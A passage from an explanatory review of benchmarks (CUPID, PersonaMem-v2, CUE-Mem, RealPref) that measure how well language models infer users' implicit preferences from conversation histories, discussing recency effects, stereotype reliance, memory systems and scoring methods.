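| Preference from the wrong context | 86% | 40% |
| Shallow inference from the request alone | 10% | 50% |
| Too vague | 2% | 6% |
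| No clear evidence for it | 2% | 4% |

If a model recommended computational methods for Dr. Chen because the user had once asked for them in a paper with Dr. Park, it would be applying a preference from the wrong context. If it inferred only that the user wants a clear and well-organised outline, the inference would be shallow, because almost anyone wants that and the model could guess it without any history. In Bayesian terms, the model would be relying on its prior.

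Llama often failed to use the earlier sessions at all, while DeepSeek-R1 used them but chose badly among them. More reasoning thus seems to have moved the failure from the first steps to the third, which is judging whether a preference applies now. But these percentages come from each model's worst responses, roughly the bottom quarter, so they don't measure how often the model made each error overall.

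### Why changed preferences looked easier

Eight of the ten models had their best F1 on changing histories, in which the user had changed their mind, and most did worst on contrastive ones. The researchers had expected models to struggle with the changing histories.

| F1 | Consistent | Contrastive | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 |
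| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.5 | 33.2 | 43.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 |

Kim and colleagues attribute this to recency. Averaged over all models, F1 was higher when the relevant sessions were closer to the end of the history, and in a history where the preference changes, the new preference always comes after the old one.

CUPID's method of building the histories makes this effect large. It places four sessions about the main context factor at random among the twelve, with the original preference in the first two and the changed one in the last two. Consistent and contrastive histories keep only the first two of these four. After the other cuts, the relevant sessions should fall at position 3.3 out of eight on average in those histories, and at 6.3 in changing ones. A model that only copied the user's latest complaints would therefore do much better on changing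 histories without detecting any change.

Changing histories also contain four sessions about the factor in the test request instead of two, which may make that factor easier to pick out. The design doesn't separate the effect of these extra sessions from the effect of recency. A fairer comparison would put the relevant sessions in the same places in every kind of history.

The two best models gained little or nothing from changing histories, which suggests that they relied less on the most recent sessions. Favoring recent sessions helps weaker models when a user has changed their mind, but misleads them when the latest complaint was about somebody else's paper.

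Newer models still have trouble with changed preferences in longer histories. In *HorizonBench* (2026), with histories of about 117,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the current preference in 28.5% of cases and the outdated one in 29.5%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did better, at 63.5% and 19.5%. Both models did slightly worse on inputs of about 5,300 tokens in which the change was implied, so length wasn't the whole problem. CUPID's result therefore shows that models can follow a new preference when the user's most recent complaints reveal it, not that they are good at keeping preferences up to date.

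### Reading summaries instead of sessions

To imitate an assistant that relies on a memory, the researchers had each model summarise every session under two headings, the user's context and their preferences, and then use its own summaries to do both tasks.

Summaries helped weak models most at inferring preferences. Mistral 7B's F1 rose from 28.6 to 41.8 and Llama 3.1 405B's from 36.2 to 43.0, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 55.8 to 53.3 and DeepSeek-R1's from 49.3 to 48.0. Summaries probably make preferences easier for a weak model to extract but omit details that a strong one could have used.

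Most of the improvement was in recall. The models found more of the true preference, but their precision stayed low, so the summaries did little to help them choose the right sessions. For memory systems, this means that recording the context in a note helps only if the assistant uses that context.

The scores for answers, by contrast, rose from 5.78 to 6.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 6.47 to 7.35 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, although Gemini's F1 fell slightly. Perhaps giving the model a list of preferences reminds it to use them, much as the extra sentence did in PrefEval.

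*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) trains an assistant to write better notes of this kind. A model judge rewards each session's note for covering everything in the messages where the simulated user insisted on a preference and for adding nothing false. CUPID suggests that such notes also need to specify when each preference applies.

### Did Claude have an advantage?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the characters and their preferences, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranked first at inferring them. Models from the same family may assign high probability to the same preferences, so the ranking may partly reflect which model generated them.

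To check, Kim and colleagues took the 64 characters on which models had done worst and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each generate 192 items with new preferences and histories. They compared the results with those on the original items for the same characters. On all three sets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at inference, followed by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best answers. They found little sign that models did better on data they had written.

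This is fairly good evidence that Claude's lead was real, though it covers only three models. It also doesn't address GPT-4o's other two roles in the main test, as simulated user and judge. GPT-4o came last of the three on both tasks, so any advantage those roles gave it wasn't large.

### How newer models do

Hou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTree*, ran three newer models on CUPID. They combined the results into a single score out of 100, the average of four F1 scores (one overall and one for each kind of history) and ten times the answer score. The same formula applied to the original results gives about 58.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 47.3 for GPT-4o.

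| | Full history | Similar passages only | PersonaTree memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56.8 | 58.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.1 | 56.7 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.8 | 50.1 | 55.8 |

With the full history, none of the three quite matches the best model of early 2025. But these are smaller or faster models, chosen to test a memory system, and there don't seem to be any published CUPID scores for the largest models of 2026. The results show that the test was still hard for cheaper models in mid-2026, but they don't show whether it is hard for the best ones.

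Searching for passages relevant to the request added less than two points, whereas showing models exactly the right sessions in the original experiment raised F1 by 18 to 30 points. The measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ordinary search often fails to find the right sessions. Two requests for help with a proof can look very similar even if one is for Dr. Chen and the other for Dr. Park.

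The memory that Hou and colleagues propose added six to seven points. It stores individual events, groups them into recurring patterns, and turns a pattern into a lasting claim about the user only after enough evidence has accumulated over time. When the assistant needs one of these claims, it can also retrieve the events that support it. For the researcher with two co-authors, those events would include the name of the person each paper was for.

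## PersonaMem-v2: clues left in everyday tasks, and reliance on stereotypes

CUPID's users complain about the assistant's drafts, so their messages are about what they want from it. In PersonaMem-v2, most cues appear while the user is asking for something else, like the line about bread in the email about the team lunch. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Microsoft and several other institutions released the dataset in December 2025. It contains 1,000 invented users with more than 20,000 preferences in total, and its test requests cover 335 topics.

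*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first PersonaMem, which was smaller and easier than PersonaMem-v2. It was built around 20 users, who mostly stated their preferences outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers 40% of its questions correctly, and a memory system from *All-in-One Memory* (2026) answers 69.2%. No system described below scores that high overall on PersonaMem-v2.

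### From a preference to a question

OpenAI's GPT-5 generated and checked all the data. It gave each user some preferences that fit a stereotype of people with their background, some that go against it, and some neutral ones. *SubtleMemory* (2026), a later test that reuses the dataset, describes one user who celebrates traditional Nigerian holidays and loves spicy jollof rice (stereotypical), Scandinavian-inspired home design (anti-stereotypical) and science fiction (neutral).

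To check these labels, Jiang and colleagues showed GPT-5 a preference on its own and asked what kind of person was most likely to have it. They then compared its guess with the actual character. The labels therefore reflect GPT-5's stereotypes, which may differ from people's. This is an advantage here, because the models they tested also came from OpenAI and probably make similar assumptions.

GPT-5 then turned each preference into a session of two to six turns, in which the user might want a message translated, a social media post written or a photo explained. It also wrote a test request with four possible answers. Beyond the filters described earlier, the researchers required that the option marked correct reflect the user's preference, and that the text contain no leftover phrases such as "Sure, here is the answer". Several model judges voted on whether each question passed each filter.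 From the roughly 30% of questions that passed every filter, the researchers set aside 5,000 for testing, 18,000 for training and 2,000 for validation.

The filter that removes questions a model can answer without the history is the hardest to get right, because a question that GPT-5 can't guess may still be easy for another model. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave two newer models the test questions without any history. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 26.6% right, about the same as random guessing, but Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B got 44.6%. A model that scores 45% on PersonaMem-v2 may therefore have learned a good deal about its users or nothing at all.

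### Better answers for typical users

Jiang and colleagues tested six OpenAI models: three versions of GPT-5 (Chat, mini and nano), the full and mini versions of GPT-4.1, and o4-mini. The table shows average accuracy, with the variation after the ± sign. Random guessing among four options would score 25%.

| Preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype | 48.9% ± 5.7 |
| Neutral | 41.6% ± 3.3 |
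| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0% ± 5.0 |
| The user's own | 42.1% ± 4.9 |
| Somebody else's | 17.5% ± 11.7 |
| Stable | 40.1% ± 2.7 |
| Changed over time | 35.4% ± 10.5 |

Accuracy was 7 points higher than for neutral preferences when a stereotype fit the user, and 9 points lower when the stereotype was misleading. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on population priors instead of the individual's behaviour.

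Even an ideal reasoner would do better on typical users, because the prior strongly affects the conclusion when evidence is weak, as the earlier "tl;dr?" example showed. But the gap should shrink as the evidence gets stronger, so a 16-point gap means either that the cues are faint or that the models make too little use of them. In both cases, the assistant gives a suitable answer about half the time to users whose tastes match their background, and a third of the time to users whose tastes don't.

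Another possible explanation is that stereotypical preferences support one another, but this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A history that mentions jollof rice, African literature and Nigerian holidays does contain several hints in the same direction. However, the same user's anti-stereotypical preferences, which include Nordic detective series, muted fabrics and Scandinavian design, also form a group. The neutral ones, such as pizza nights and crosswords, have little in common, yet models did better on them than on the anti-stereotypical ones.

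A cleaner way to separate the prior from the individual evidence is to swap the history. In *APeB* (2026), GPT-4.1 had to tell which of two products a shopper had bought. It was right 68.3% of the time with no history, 67.7% with another shopper's history and 79.3% with the shopper's own. Since guessing would give 50%, general knowledge contributed about 18 points and the shopper's own behaviour another 11. (Testers can also make stereotypes useless from the start by choosing preferences that a user's background doesn't predict.)

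### Labels or behaviour in the notes

The stereotype gap affects what an assistant should write in its memory. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that were given a demographic profile of a person. For five of seven models, the profile brought answers closer to people's real ones on average, but only by pulling them towards a typical member of the group. Real conversations partly offset this effect. Adding typical values from the World Values Survey to the profile made it worse, and a measure of uniformity in GPT-5.1's answers rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. A memory note such as "asked for muted fabrics, twice" should therefore be safer than "Nigerian, likes tradition".

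*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026), which reuses PersonaMem-v2's users, reports a similar result. When GPT-4o mini read the full history, it used stereotypical preferences better than anti-stereotypical ones. The pattern reversed when the same model worked with memory systems. Notes extracted from a user's sessions may help because they give the model direct evidence about that user, which can outweigh the stereotype.

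It may be hard to suppress stereotypes without losing useful personalisation. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that can guess a user's gender from their voice. The models that stereotyped less also tended to adapt less when the user asked for an answer suited to their gender.

### Somebody else's taste, and tastes that change

The 17.5% for other people's preferences is below the guessing rate, so on average the models didn't merely fail to work out whose preference it was. Something drew them to a wrong answer. Suppose a model falls for the other person's preference on a share *s* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Then

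$$0.25\,(1 - s) = 0.175, \qquad s = 0.3$$

so it would be misled on 30% of the questions. If it also solved some of them properly, it would have to be misled more often to end up at the same score. The results varied widely, so some models probably did no worse than chance.

A user might ask an assistant to translate a friend's message that says "I could live on sushi". The user would be just as likely to paste in that message whether they loved sushi or hated it. By Bayes' rule, the message should therefore leave the assistant's odds that the user likes sushi unchanged, but a model that treats every preference in the text as the user's own will recommend sushi.

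The average is 5 points lower for changed preferences than for stable ones, but the spread is more than 10 points, so the difference is weak evidence about models in general. Changed preferences are also hard to score. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a user who was interested in vegetarian recipes starts a fitness routine and asks for high-protein meals. The user may have gone back to eating meat, or may want more vegetarian protein, such as lentils. To answer well, an assistant has to decide whether the new preference replaces the old one or adds to it.

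### Two ranges for the leading models

Jiang and colleagues report two score ranges for leading models. Their abstract gives 37–48% for "frontier" models, without specifying the answer format. Their results give 40–55% for GPT-5 variants across multiple-choice and written answers. *RealCompanion* (2026) merges the two ranges into 37–55%.

The second range is more useful because it is tied to specific models and formats. Its upper end is higher, so the first range must either leave out the best GPT-5 results or average them with weaker ones. GPT-5-Chat fits both ranges, with 45.6% on multiple choice and 46.2% on written answers. The highest scores came from GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, so GPT-5-mini probably scored the 55%.

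The headline result is that a small trained model outperforms GPT-5, but the figures quoted for GPT-5 come from GPT-5-Chat, which was not the strongest GPT-5 model tested.

### Why a shorter history didn't help

Removing the filler about code and mathematics shortened the longer histories from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 but didn't significantly improve accuracy. It should have helped a great deal if the models had struggled to find cues in so much text. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is interpreting the cues, and the reasoning models' higher accuracy supports this conclusion.

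However, this filler may have been unusually easy to ignore, because a session about a sorting algorithm looks nothing like a request for dinner ideas. The remaining 32,000 tokens are full of the same user's other preferences, which may be harder to ignore. In CUPID, models did much better when they saw only the relevant sessions. The experiment suggests that length alone does little harm, but it doesn't show how much the user's other conversations distract the model.

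Feng, Ma and Chersoni looked at the cues themselves. They took 1,000 preferences from 50 of the dataset's users and put each into three sessions. For a pollen allergy, the user might:

- say outright that they get hay fever every spring;
- want an email polished that mentions sneezing and suggests meeting at a tea house instead of the park, which is the kind of session PersonaMem-v2 uses;
- talk at length about watery eyes on windy days and ask for tablets that won't make them sleepy, without mentioning an allergy.

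The researchers then asked each model directly about the preference ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| | Stated outright | Side detail | Main topic, never stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 99.5% | 56.1% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 99.3% | 49.0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 37.2% | 60.7% |

The models had more trouble with side details than with preferences they had to deduce from a whole conversation, partly because a whole conversation contains more clues than one line in an email. But the gap also suggests that much of PersonaMem-v2's difficulty lies in the first step, noticing that a detail is evidence about the user.

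In a separate session, the researchers asked for something to which the preference was relevant, such as a plan for a spring picnic. Claude 4.6 Sonnet considered side details in 42.7% of these cases.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni also examined 168 cases in which Mem0, a memory system running on GPT-4o mini, answered the direct question about a side detail correctly but ignored the preference in the practical request. Giving the model the original session fixed 11% of these cases. Stating the preference in plain words fixed another 70%, and the remaining 19% failed even then. They classify the 70% as failures of comprehension. But the system could name the preference when asked, so many of these cases look more like those in PrefEval, where models needed a reminder to use what they could already work out.

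### Training a small model to infer

Jiang and colleagues also used their dataset to train Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. They tried two methods. In the first, the model reads the whole history of up to 32,000 tokens:

1. The model learns from example answers for 300 training steps.
2. It then receives a history and a request, reasons about them and writes eight separate answers.
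3. Each answer earns a reward. For multiple choice, the reward depends on whether the choice is correct. For written answers, three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge whether the text reflects the user's true preference.
4. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the eight rewards. It makes answers that did better than the group's average more likely in future, and the others less likely.

If two of eight answers are right and each earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are right or all are wrong, no answer differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from them. Training repeats steps 2 to 4 on 32 questions at a time, and about 500 rounds cover the 18,000 training questions once.

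Four in five of these questions were multiple choice. Compared with training on the mixture, training on multiple choice alone lowered performance on written answers by 13.1%. Training on written answers alone lowered performance on multiple choice by 18.2%, and even on written answers by 3.7%. The researchers suspect that the judges' verdicts are too inconsistent to learn from on their own, while multiple choice gives a reliable signal.

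In the second method, the model never sees the whole history at once. The researchers cut the history into eight chunks of at most 5,000 tokens. After reading each chunk, the model rewrites a memory of at most 2,048 tokens:

$$M_i = f_\theta(C_i, M_{i-1}), \qquad \hat{y} = f_\theta(M_T, q)$$

Here *C<sub>i</sub>* is the current chunk, *M<sub>i−1</sub>* is the memory so far and *M<sub>i</sub>* is the updated memory. After the last chunk, *C<sub>T</sub>*, the same model *f* produces the answer *ŷ* from only the final memory and the request *q*. Training changes the parameters *θ*.

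The model has to decide what to keep before it knows the request. If it drops the line about bread while rewriting the third chunk, that information is gone. The model is rewarded only at the end, when it answers the request, and training applies that reward to all the earlier rewrites. Over many examples, the model should learn which details tend to matter later. One memory it wrote records that the user likes outdoor activities in spring but avoids grassy places because of a mild pollen allergy.

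| | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on full histories | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained to keep a memory | 55.2% | 60.7% |

The memory raised scores more on written answers (4.7 points) than on multiple choice (1.4 points), probably because written answers lack the hints that multiple-choice options give and so depend more on the notes.

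The memory is one-sixteenth as long as the history, so each later request takes less compute. The model still has to read the whole history once to write the memory, so the amount of compute saved depends on how often the user comes back. Because the memory is ordinary text, users can read and correct it, as they can with the notes that ChatGPT and similar products keep.

### How much of the gain is specific to the dataset?

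No user appears in both the training and the test questions, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But GPT-5 wrote both sets with the same procedure, and may have hidden preferences or worded correct options in similar ways. Every question also has a relevant preference somewhere in the history, so a model learns that looking for one always helps. The higher scores on written answers show that the model learned more than how to recognise a correct option. However, GPT-5-Chat graded those answers in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-5-Chat rates highly.

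Jiang and colleagues tested their trained models only on PersonaMem-v2, so their results can't separate these explanations from a general skill. Lu, Guo and colleagues came closer by also using a second test. They trained a model on PersonaMem-v2's training data to write notes about users, then gave the notes to two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. On PersonaMem-v2, training the note-writer raised both models' accuracy by about 14 points. On VitaBench 2.0, a test from other researchers in which an agent orders deliveries and books travel, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score from 0.290 to 0.357 but slightly lowered Qwen3.5-397B's, from 0.341 to 0.329.

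So some of what a model learns from this dataset carries over, but less reliably than you would expect from the gains on the dataset's own test. Han and colleagues' result is more encouraging. Their memory system trained on just 423 examples from the first PersonaMem and scored 69% on PrefEval's implicit preferences, a test it hadn't trained on.

### Later models

The newest published scores come from the same HabitusMem study and use the 32,000-token histories.

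| Multiple choice | No history | Full history | HabitusMem notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.6% | 56.9% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.6% | 52.7% | 48.4% |

Qwen3.5-397B has about a hundred times as many parameters as the small model that Jiang and colleagues trained, but scores less than two points higher. Including the conversation history raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 26 points and Qwen's by 12. On questions of general knowledge, Qwen did worse with the history (51.9%) than without it (64.4%), so past conversations may have interfered with its answers to questions it could already get right.

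The results are less favourable for written answers. With the history, Qwen's score fell from 0.256 to 0.227 on a scale from 0 to 1, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.291 to 0.302. With the notes, they scored 0.326 and 0.382. Lu, Guo and colleagues suggest that seeing the options in multiple choice helps the model recognise the right preference in the history. If so, the multiple-choice scores overstate how well these models would infer preferences in ordinary use.

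Memory systems' scores vary widely even with the same model. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared seven systems using GPT-4.1-mini, and scores ranged from 38.7% to 53.3%. A simple search over the original conversations came third, with 49.6%. There seem to be no published PersonaMem-v2 scores for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

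### Cues in the background of pictures and sound

People also send assistants photos and voice messages, which can contain cues that nobody put into words. *CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models pick up these cues. It has 20 invented users, whose 648 sessions include 496 images and 2,228 audio clips. In one history, the user talks about cycling, a mint plant and their cat, with sounds of chopping and frying in the background of three sessions. The model must then pick the picture that shows the user's everyday cooking habit, and the correct one shows someone preparing and stir-frying fresh food.

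A single sound or object is weak evidence of a preference, since a yoga mat at the edge of a photo might belong to a flatmate. The researchers therefore planned for each implicit preference to appear in at least three events. In the explicit version of the test, users talk about their preferences or show them at the centre of a picture.

Most of the systems first convert images and sound to text. The table shows average accuracy on three tasks: recalling people, pets and objects; recognising habits; and making recommendations. Each question has four options. "Clean description" means the model reads a plain text version of the relevant clues instead of the history.

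| | Explicit, full history | Implicit, full history | Implicit, clean description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 76.9% | 38.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.4% | 37.5% | 78.4% |
| People | 83.2% | 82.8% | 86.5% |

The models could answer the questions once they had the clues in plain words, so most of the difficulty was in getting the clues. Some of that difficulty came from the image captions. If a caption mentions the cat on the sofa but not the yoga mat behind it, a model relying on the caption cannot know about the mat. On questions that depended on images, more detailed captions raised implicit accuracy from 26.9% to 46.4%. They also increased the text that a simple search system retrieved for each question from 1,900 tokens with medium-length captions to 7,000.

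Models that process the original pictures and recordings also did poorly on implicit cues, with the best, Qwen3-Omni, scoring 51.4%. People who went through the same material scored 54.2%, compared with 82.8% for those who read the text version. People evidently overlook background details too, but when a caption mentions the yoga mat, readers don't have to spot it themselves.

For another set of questions, the history doesn't support any answer, and the model should say so. Some of these questions attribute the user's preference to a relative. Qwen3.6-35B systems correctly declined 97.2% of the questions when the underlying cues were implicit, but only 63.2% when they were explicit. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the models having missed most of the implicit cues, which left them nothing to misapply, rather than to better judgement. With the more detailed image captions,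 correct refusals on implicit questions fell by 16.9 points.

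## RealPref: from plain statement to irony and reported experience

PrefEval counts the librarian's remark about "a gluten-free snack" as an implicit cue, although the remark names the intolerance. RealPref, a test from researchers at the National University of Singapore, classes such remarks as explicit. The researchers released it in March 2026 and have since revised it to include newer models. It covers 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences, and it expresses preferences in four ways, two explicit and two implicit.

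The researchers began with one-sentence descriptions of people and had a language model expand each into a profile with a life history. Every preference has a reason and a dated event that started it. They asked for unusual tastes that aren't always sensible, such as fast food late at night, because a model could guess without any history that somebody likes fresh vegetables.

Ten preferences per user come up in conversation. That leaves 300 that never do, and an assistant has to deduce these from the others.

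### The gym in four versions

One user, a makeup artist, avoids gym routines because they bore her, and would rather do something spontaneous like dancing at a community event.

| Form | What she tells the assistant | What the assistant has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | She avoids gym routines because they are monotonous, and prefers dancing | Nothing; it only has to remember |
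| Mention in context | The same, partway through a conversation on a related subject | That this sentence matters beyond the conversation |
| Stylistic expression | She has "never understood how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every single day" | That she is talking about her own taste, and that she objects to the repetition |
| Reported experience | She plans to start a fitness routine; in a later session, she has danced in a flash mob and loved it | That the later session overrides the plan, and why |

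For the stylistic form, the language model writing the user's lines had to avoid words such as "like", "prefer" and "dislike" and use rhetorical questions, metaphors, contrasts or emotion instead. People can still state a preference plainly without those words. The makeup artist adds that she'd "rather end up in a train of laughter" on a dance floor than count repetitions in front of a mirror, which is about as plain as saying "prefer". Other hints are much more ambiguous. To suggest that a user prefers science fiction to art films, the instructions give the example of a remark about having watched *Blade Runner 2049* five times, which someone who loves art films might also have done.

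Reported experience is spread over two or three sessions, and the instructions require that nobody could infer the preference from any one of them. In the first session, the makeup artist asks how to stick to a fitness routine and admits to "zoning out" on the treadmill. If an assistant recorded "wants to start a gym routine" in its memory at that point and never revised the note, it would later give her the wrong advice. In the second session, she says that the flash mob was more fun than any gym session she has had and that she will look for more dancing. An attentive reader could infer most of the preference from the second session alone, with the first mainly supplying the reason, so this example is easier than the rule intends.

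The assistant's own replies also make some cues easier to interpret. After the treadmill remark, the assistant says that gym routines can become "a bit mechanical" and suggests joining a local dance group. This reply partly explains the irony to a model that reads the history later.

### What multiple choice gives away

The makeup artist eventually asks for ways to stay active in her free time. As in PrefEval, the researchers chose requests where a generic answer is likely to violate the user's preference. They prepared each request in multiple-choice, true-or-false, and open-answer formats.

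Her four options are community dance events, gym classes several nights a week, a daily exercise programme at home, and a weightlifting schedule. Three of them are routines and one isn't, so a model could pick the right answer just because it is the odd one out. To measure this, the researchers ran a blind test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered without seeing any conversation. It got 56.3% right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

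They suspect that dislikes cause the problem. If a user dislikes something, every wrong option has to be an example of it, so the wrong options resemble one another. But the same thing can happen when a preference also includes something the user likes. Another user prefers traditional accommodation to modern hotels, and the options for a trip to Japan are a ryokan (a traditional inn), a hotel full of smart technology, a capsule hotel and a Western-style hotel with a rooftop bar.

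The true-or-false version takes one option at a time. The user asks for ways to stay active and adds a question such as whether community dance events would suit her. With no other options to compare, Gemini's blind score was 54.6%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. If the wording gives away the answer to a share *s* of the questions and the model guesses on the rest, the two scores imply

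$$s + 0.25\,(1 - s) = 0.563 \;\Rightarrow\; s \approx 0.42$$

$$s + 0.5\,(1 - s) = 0.546 \;\Rightarrow\; s \approx 0.09$$

So the options would give away about 42% of the multiple-choice questions, against 9% of the true-or-false ones.

The easy test was an opposite check, used to find out whether the implicit cues are clear enough to understand. Gemini saw only the sessions containing the cue, followed by the question. In the true-or-false format, it scored 96.9% on stylistic expression and 95.2% on reported experience. Even a small, fast model can evidently recognize irony, and piece together a preference from several sessions, when it has nothing else to read. People scored 98% and 96% on a sample of 200 questions, but these results are harder to interpret because people answered only in the multiple-choice format and there is no human blind score for comparison.

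True-or-false questions still help the model because the user brings up the subject of the preference by asking about dance events. In ordinary use, the assistant has to think of it unprompted. The researchers therefore treat open answers as the main version of the test. The models rank in much the same order in all three formats, but OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini lead by a much wider margin on open answers.

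Some tests that appear to use open answers don't. The generation task in the first PersonaMem gave the model four ready-made replies and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability to. This measures whether a model can identify a suitable reply without requiring it to write one.

### How the judge scores an open answer

Claude Sonnet 4 gives each answer three scores from 1 to 5, which measure whether the answer shows awareness of the preference, whether its suggestions match it, and whether its advice is useful.

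The scale for suggestions accounts for how strong the preference is. An answer that recommends both dancing and the gym gets a 3 if the user merely prefers dancing, but a 2 if she won't go to a gym at all. Recommending only the gym gets a 1 in both cases.

On the awareness scale, every score above 1 requires the answer to mention the preference. A friend who knew the makeup artist would probably tell her about Thursday's salsa night without first saying that she hates treadmills, but the scale has no clear place for such an answer. A 5 for suggestions also requires an answer "consistently centered on the preference". A model that adapts to its users without mentioning their preferences may therefore look less capable on RealPref than it is.

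The judge's scores matched human scores fairly well, with a correlation of 0.88 on 100 answers, although the human judges were contributors to the project. On 2,000 answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with those of a second model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Who loses most when users are less direct

The researchers compared the four forms using open answers and histories of about 37,000 tokens. Average scores fell from explicit to implicit cues, most clearly for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. They then tested each difference by counting how often a model did better with one form than with another. A difference counts in the table only if it was statistically significant on all three scales.

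| | Direct statement better than each other form | Mention in context better than both implicit forms | Stylistic expression better than reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | yes | yes | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | yes | no | no |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B | no | no | no |

Even the GPT-5 models did not reliably do worse on reported experience than on stylised remarks, though reported experience requires combining information across sessions. One explanation is that users give more clues when they tell a story, as in Feng, Ma and Chersoni's hay fever example.

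Gemini and DeepSeek did worse as soon as a plain statement of the preference became part of a longer conversation. Their performance did not reliably drop further when the user only implied the preference. Their difficulty seems to start with detecting the cue, before any inference is needed.

Llama and Qwen showed no reliable difference between explicit and implicit cues. The researchers suggest this is because these models hardly use preferences in open answers, however the user expresses them. A model that always recommends the gym gets the same low score whether the makeup artist said outright that she hates it or joked about treadmills, so a small gap is a good sign only if both scores are high. PrefEval had the same problem after ten turns of filler.

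DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out in April 2026 and accepts about a million tokens, so it is surprising that it ranked close to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In a sample of 30% of the test, it scored 67.9% on true-or-false questions about reported experience, and GPT-5 mini scored 81.5%. After allowing for guesses as before, DeepSeek answered an estimated 36% of the questions correctly without guessing, and GPT-5 mini 63%. Repeated runs gave almost the same scores. None of the models is among the strongest of late 2026, for which there seem to be no published RealPref results.

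### Filler between the cues and filler after them

The researchers also varied the length of the history, using only preferences expressed through reported experience. The scores of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell significantly at each increase, from 2,000 tokens to 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000. Qwen3-235B's score fell significantly only at the first increase, and Gemini's did not fall significantly at any, perhaps because their scores were already low.

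Removing the filler from PersonaMem-v2, by contrast, barely helped. The test format may explain part of the difference, because PersonaMem-v2 relied partly on multiple choice, while these models had to recall the preference unaided.

At 142,000 tokens, RealPref has two versions of the history. One puts filler between the sessions that contain cues, and the other puts all of it after them, just before the test request. The second version moves the cues farther from the request. For example, if half of the history were filler and it were spread evenly, the average cue would be 71,000 tokens from the request, and a few cues would be very close to it. If the filler came last, the average distance would be about 106,500 tokens (71,000 of filler plus half of the other 71,000), and no cue would be closer than 71,000.

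GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did significantly worse when the filler came last, as it would if a user talked about the gym and then spent a month asking about spreadsheets. The other models showed no reliable difference. For the GPT-5 models, distance from the cues to the request did more damage than filler between the cues. You might have expected the opposite for a preference that emerges over several sessions, because filler between the cues separates the pieces that a model has to combine. The result is consistent with the recency effect in CUPID.

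### A reminder, worked examples and search

The researchers tried three remedies on histories with the filler at the end. The simplest is a reminder like the one in PrefEval. The public leaderboard in Amazon Science's *PrefEval Benchmark* ranks models by their scores with that reminder.

The second remedy adds three worked examples, each with a preference, a request and a good answer. In one, a user who likes small guesthouses and wants to meet local tennis players asks where to stay in Barcelona. The prompt also has to tell the model not to confuse the preferences in the examples with the actual user's own.

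The third is a similarity search like PrefEval's, which repeats five earlier exchanges at the end. The full history stays in place, so the search only directs the model to certain parts of it.

At 142,000 tokens, the reminder, the worked examples and the search helped GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini about equally. The prompts for the examples and the search also contain the one-sentence reminder, so the extra material seems to have added little for these models. The reminder alone also added the fewest tokens, about 35 per request, compared with roughly 1,200 for the search and 2,100 for the examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B did best with the search.

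At 247,000 tokens, the GPT-5 models did best with the search too. The history fitted within their 400,000-token limit, but they apparently could no longer find the cues well enough for a reminder to work. A model's token limit is therefore a poor guide to how far back it can pick up a hint.

Similarity search can fail when experience changes a user's mind. A request for ways to stay active resembles the session in which the makeup artist planned a gym routine at least as much as the one about the flash mob. If the search returns the gym session, the model is given a plan the user has abandoned.

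Writing notes in advance that merge the sessions could avoid this. In a small extra experiment, the researchers compared the search with the memory system Mem0 at 142,000 tokens. The table shows the average awareness score out of 5.

| | Direct statement | Stylistic expression | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 4.45 | 3.89 | 3.70 |
| Mem0 | 4.48 | 4.22 | 4.29 |

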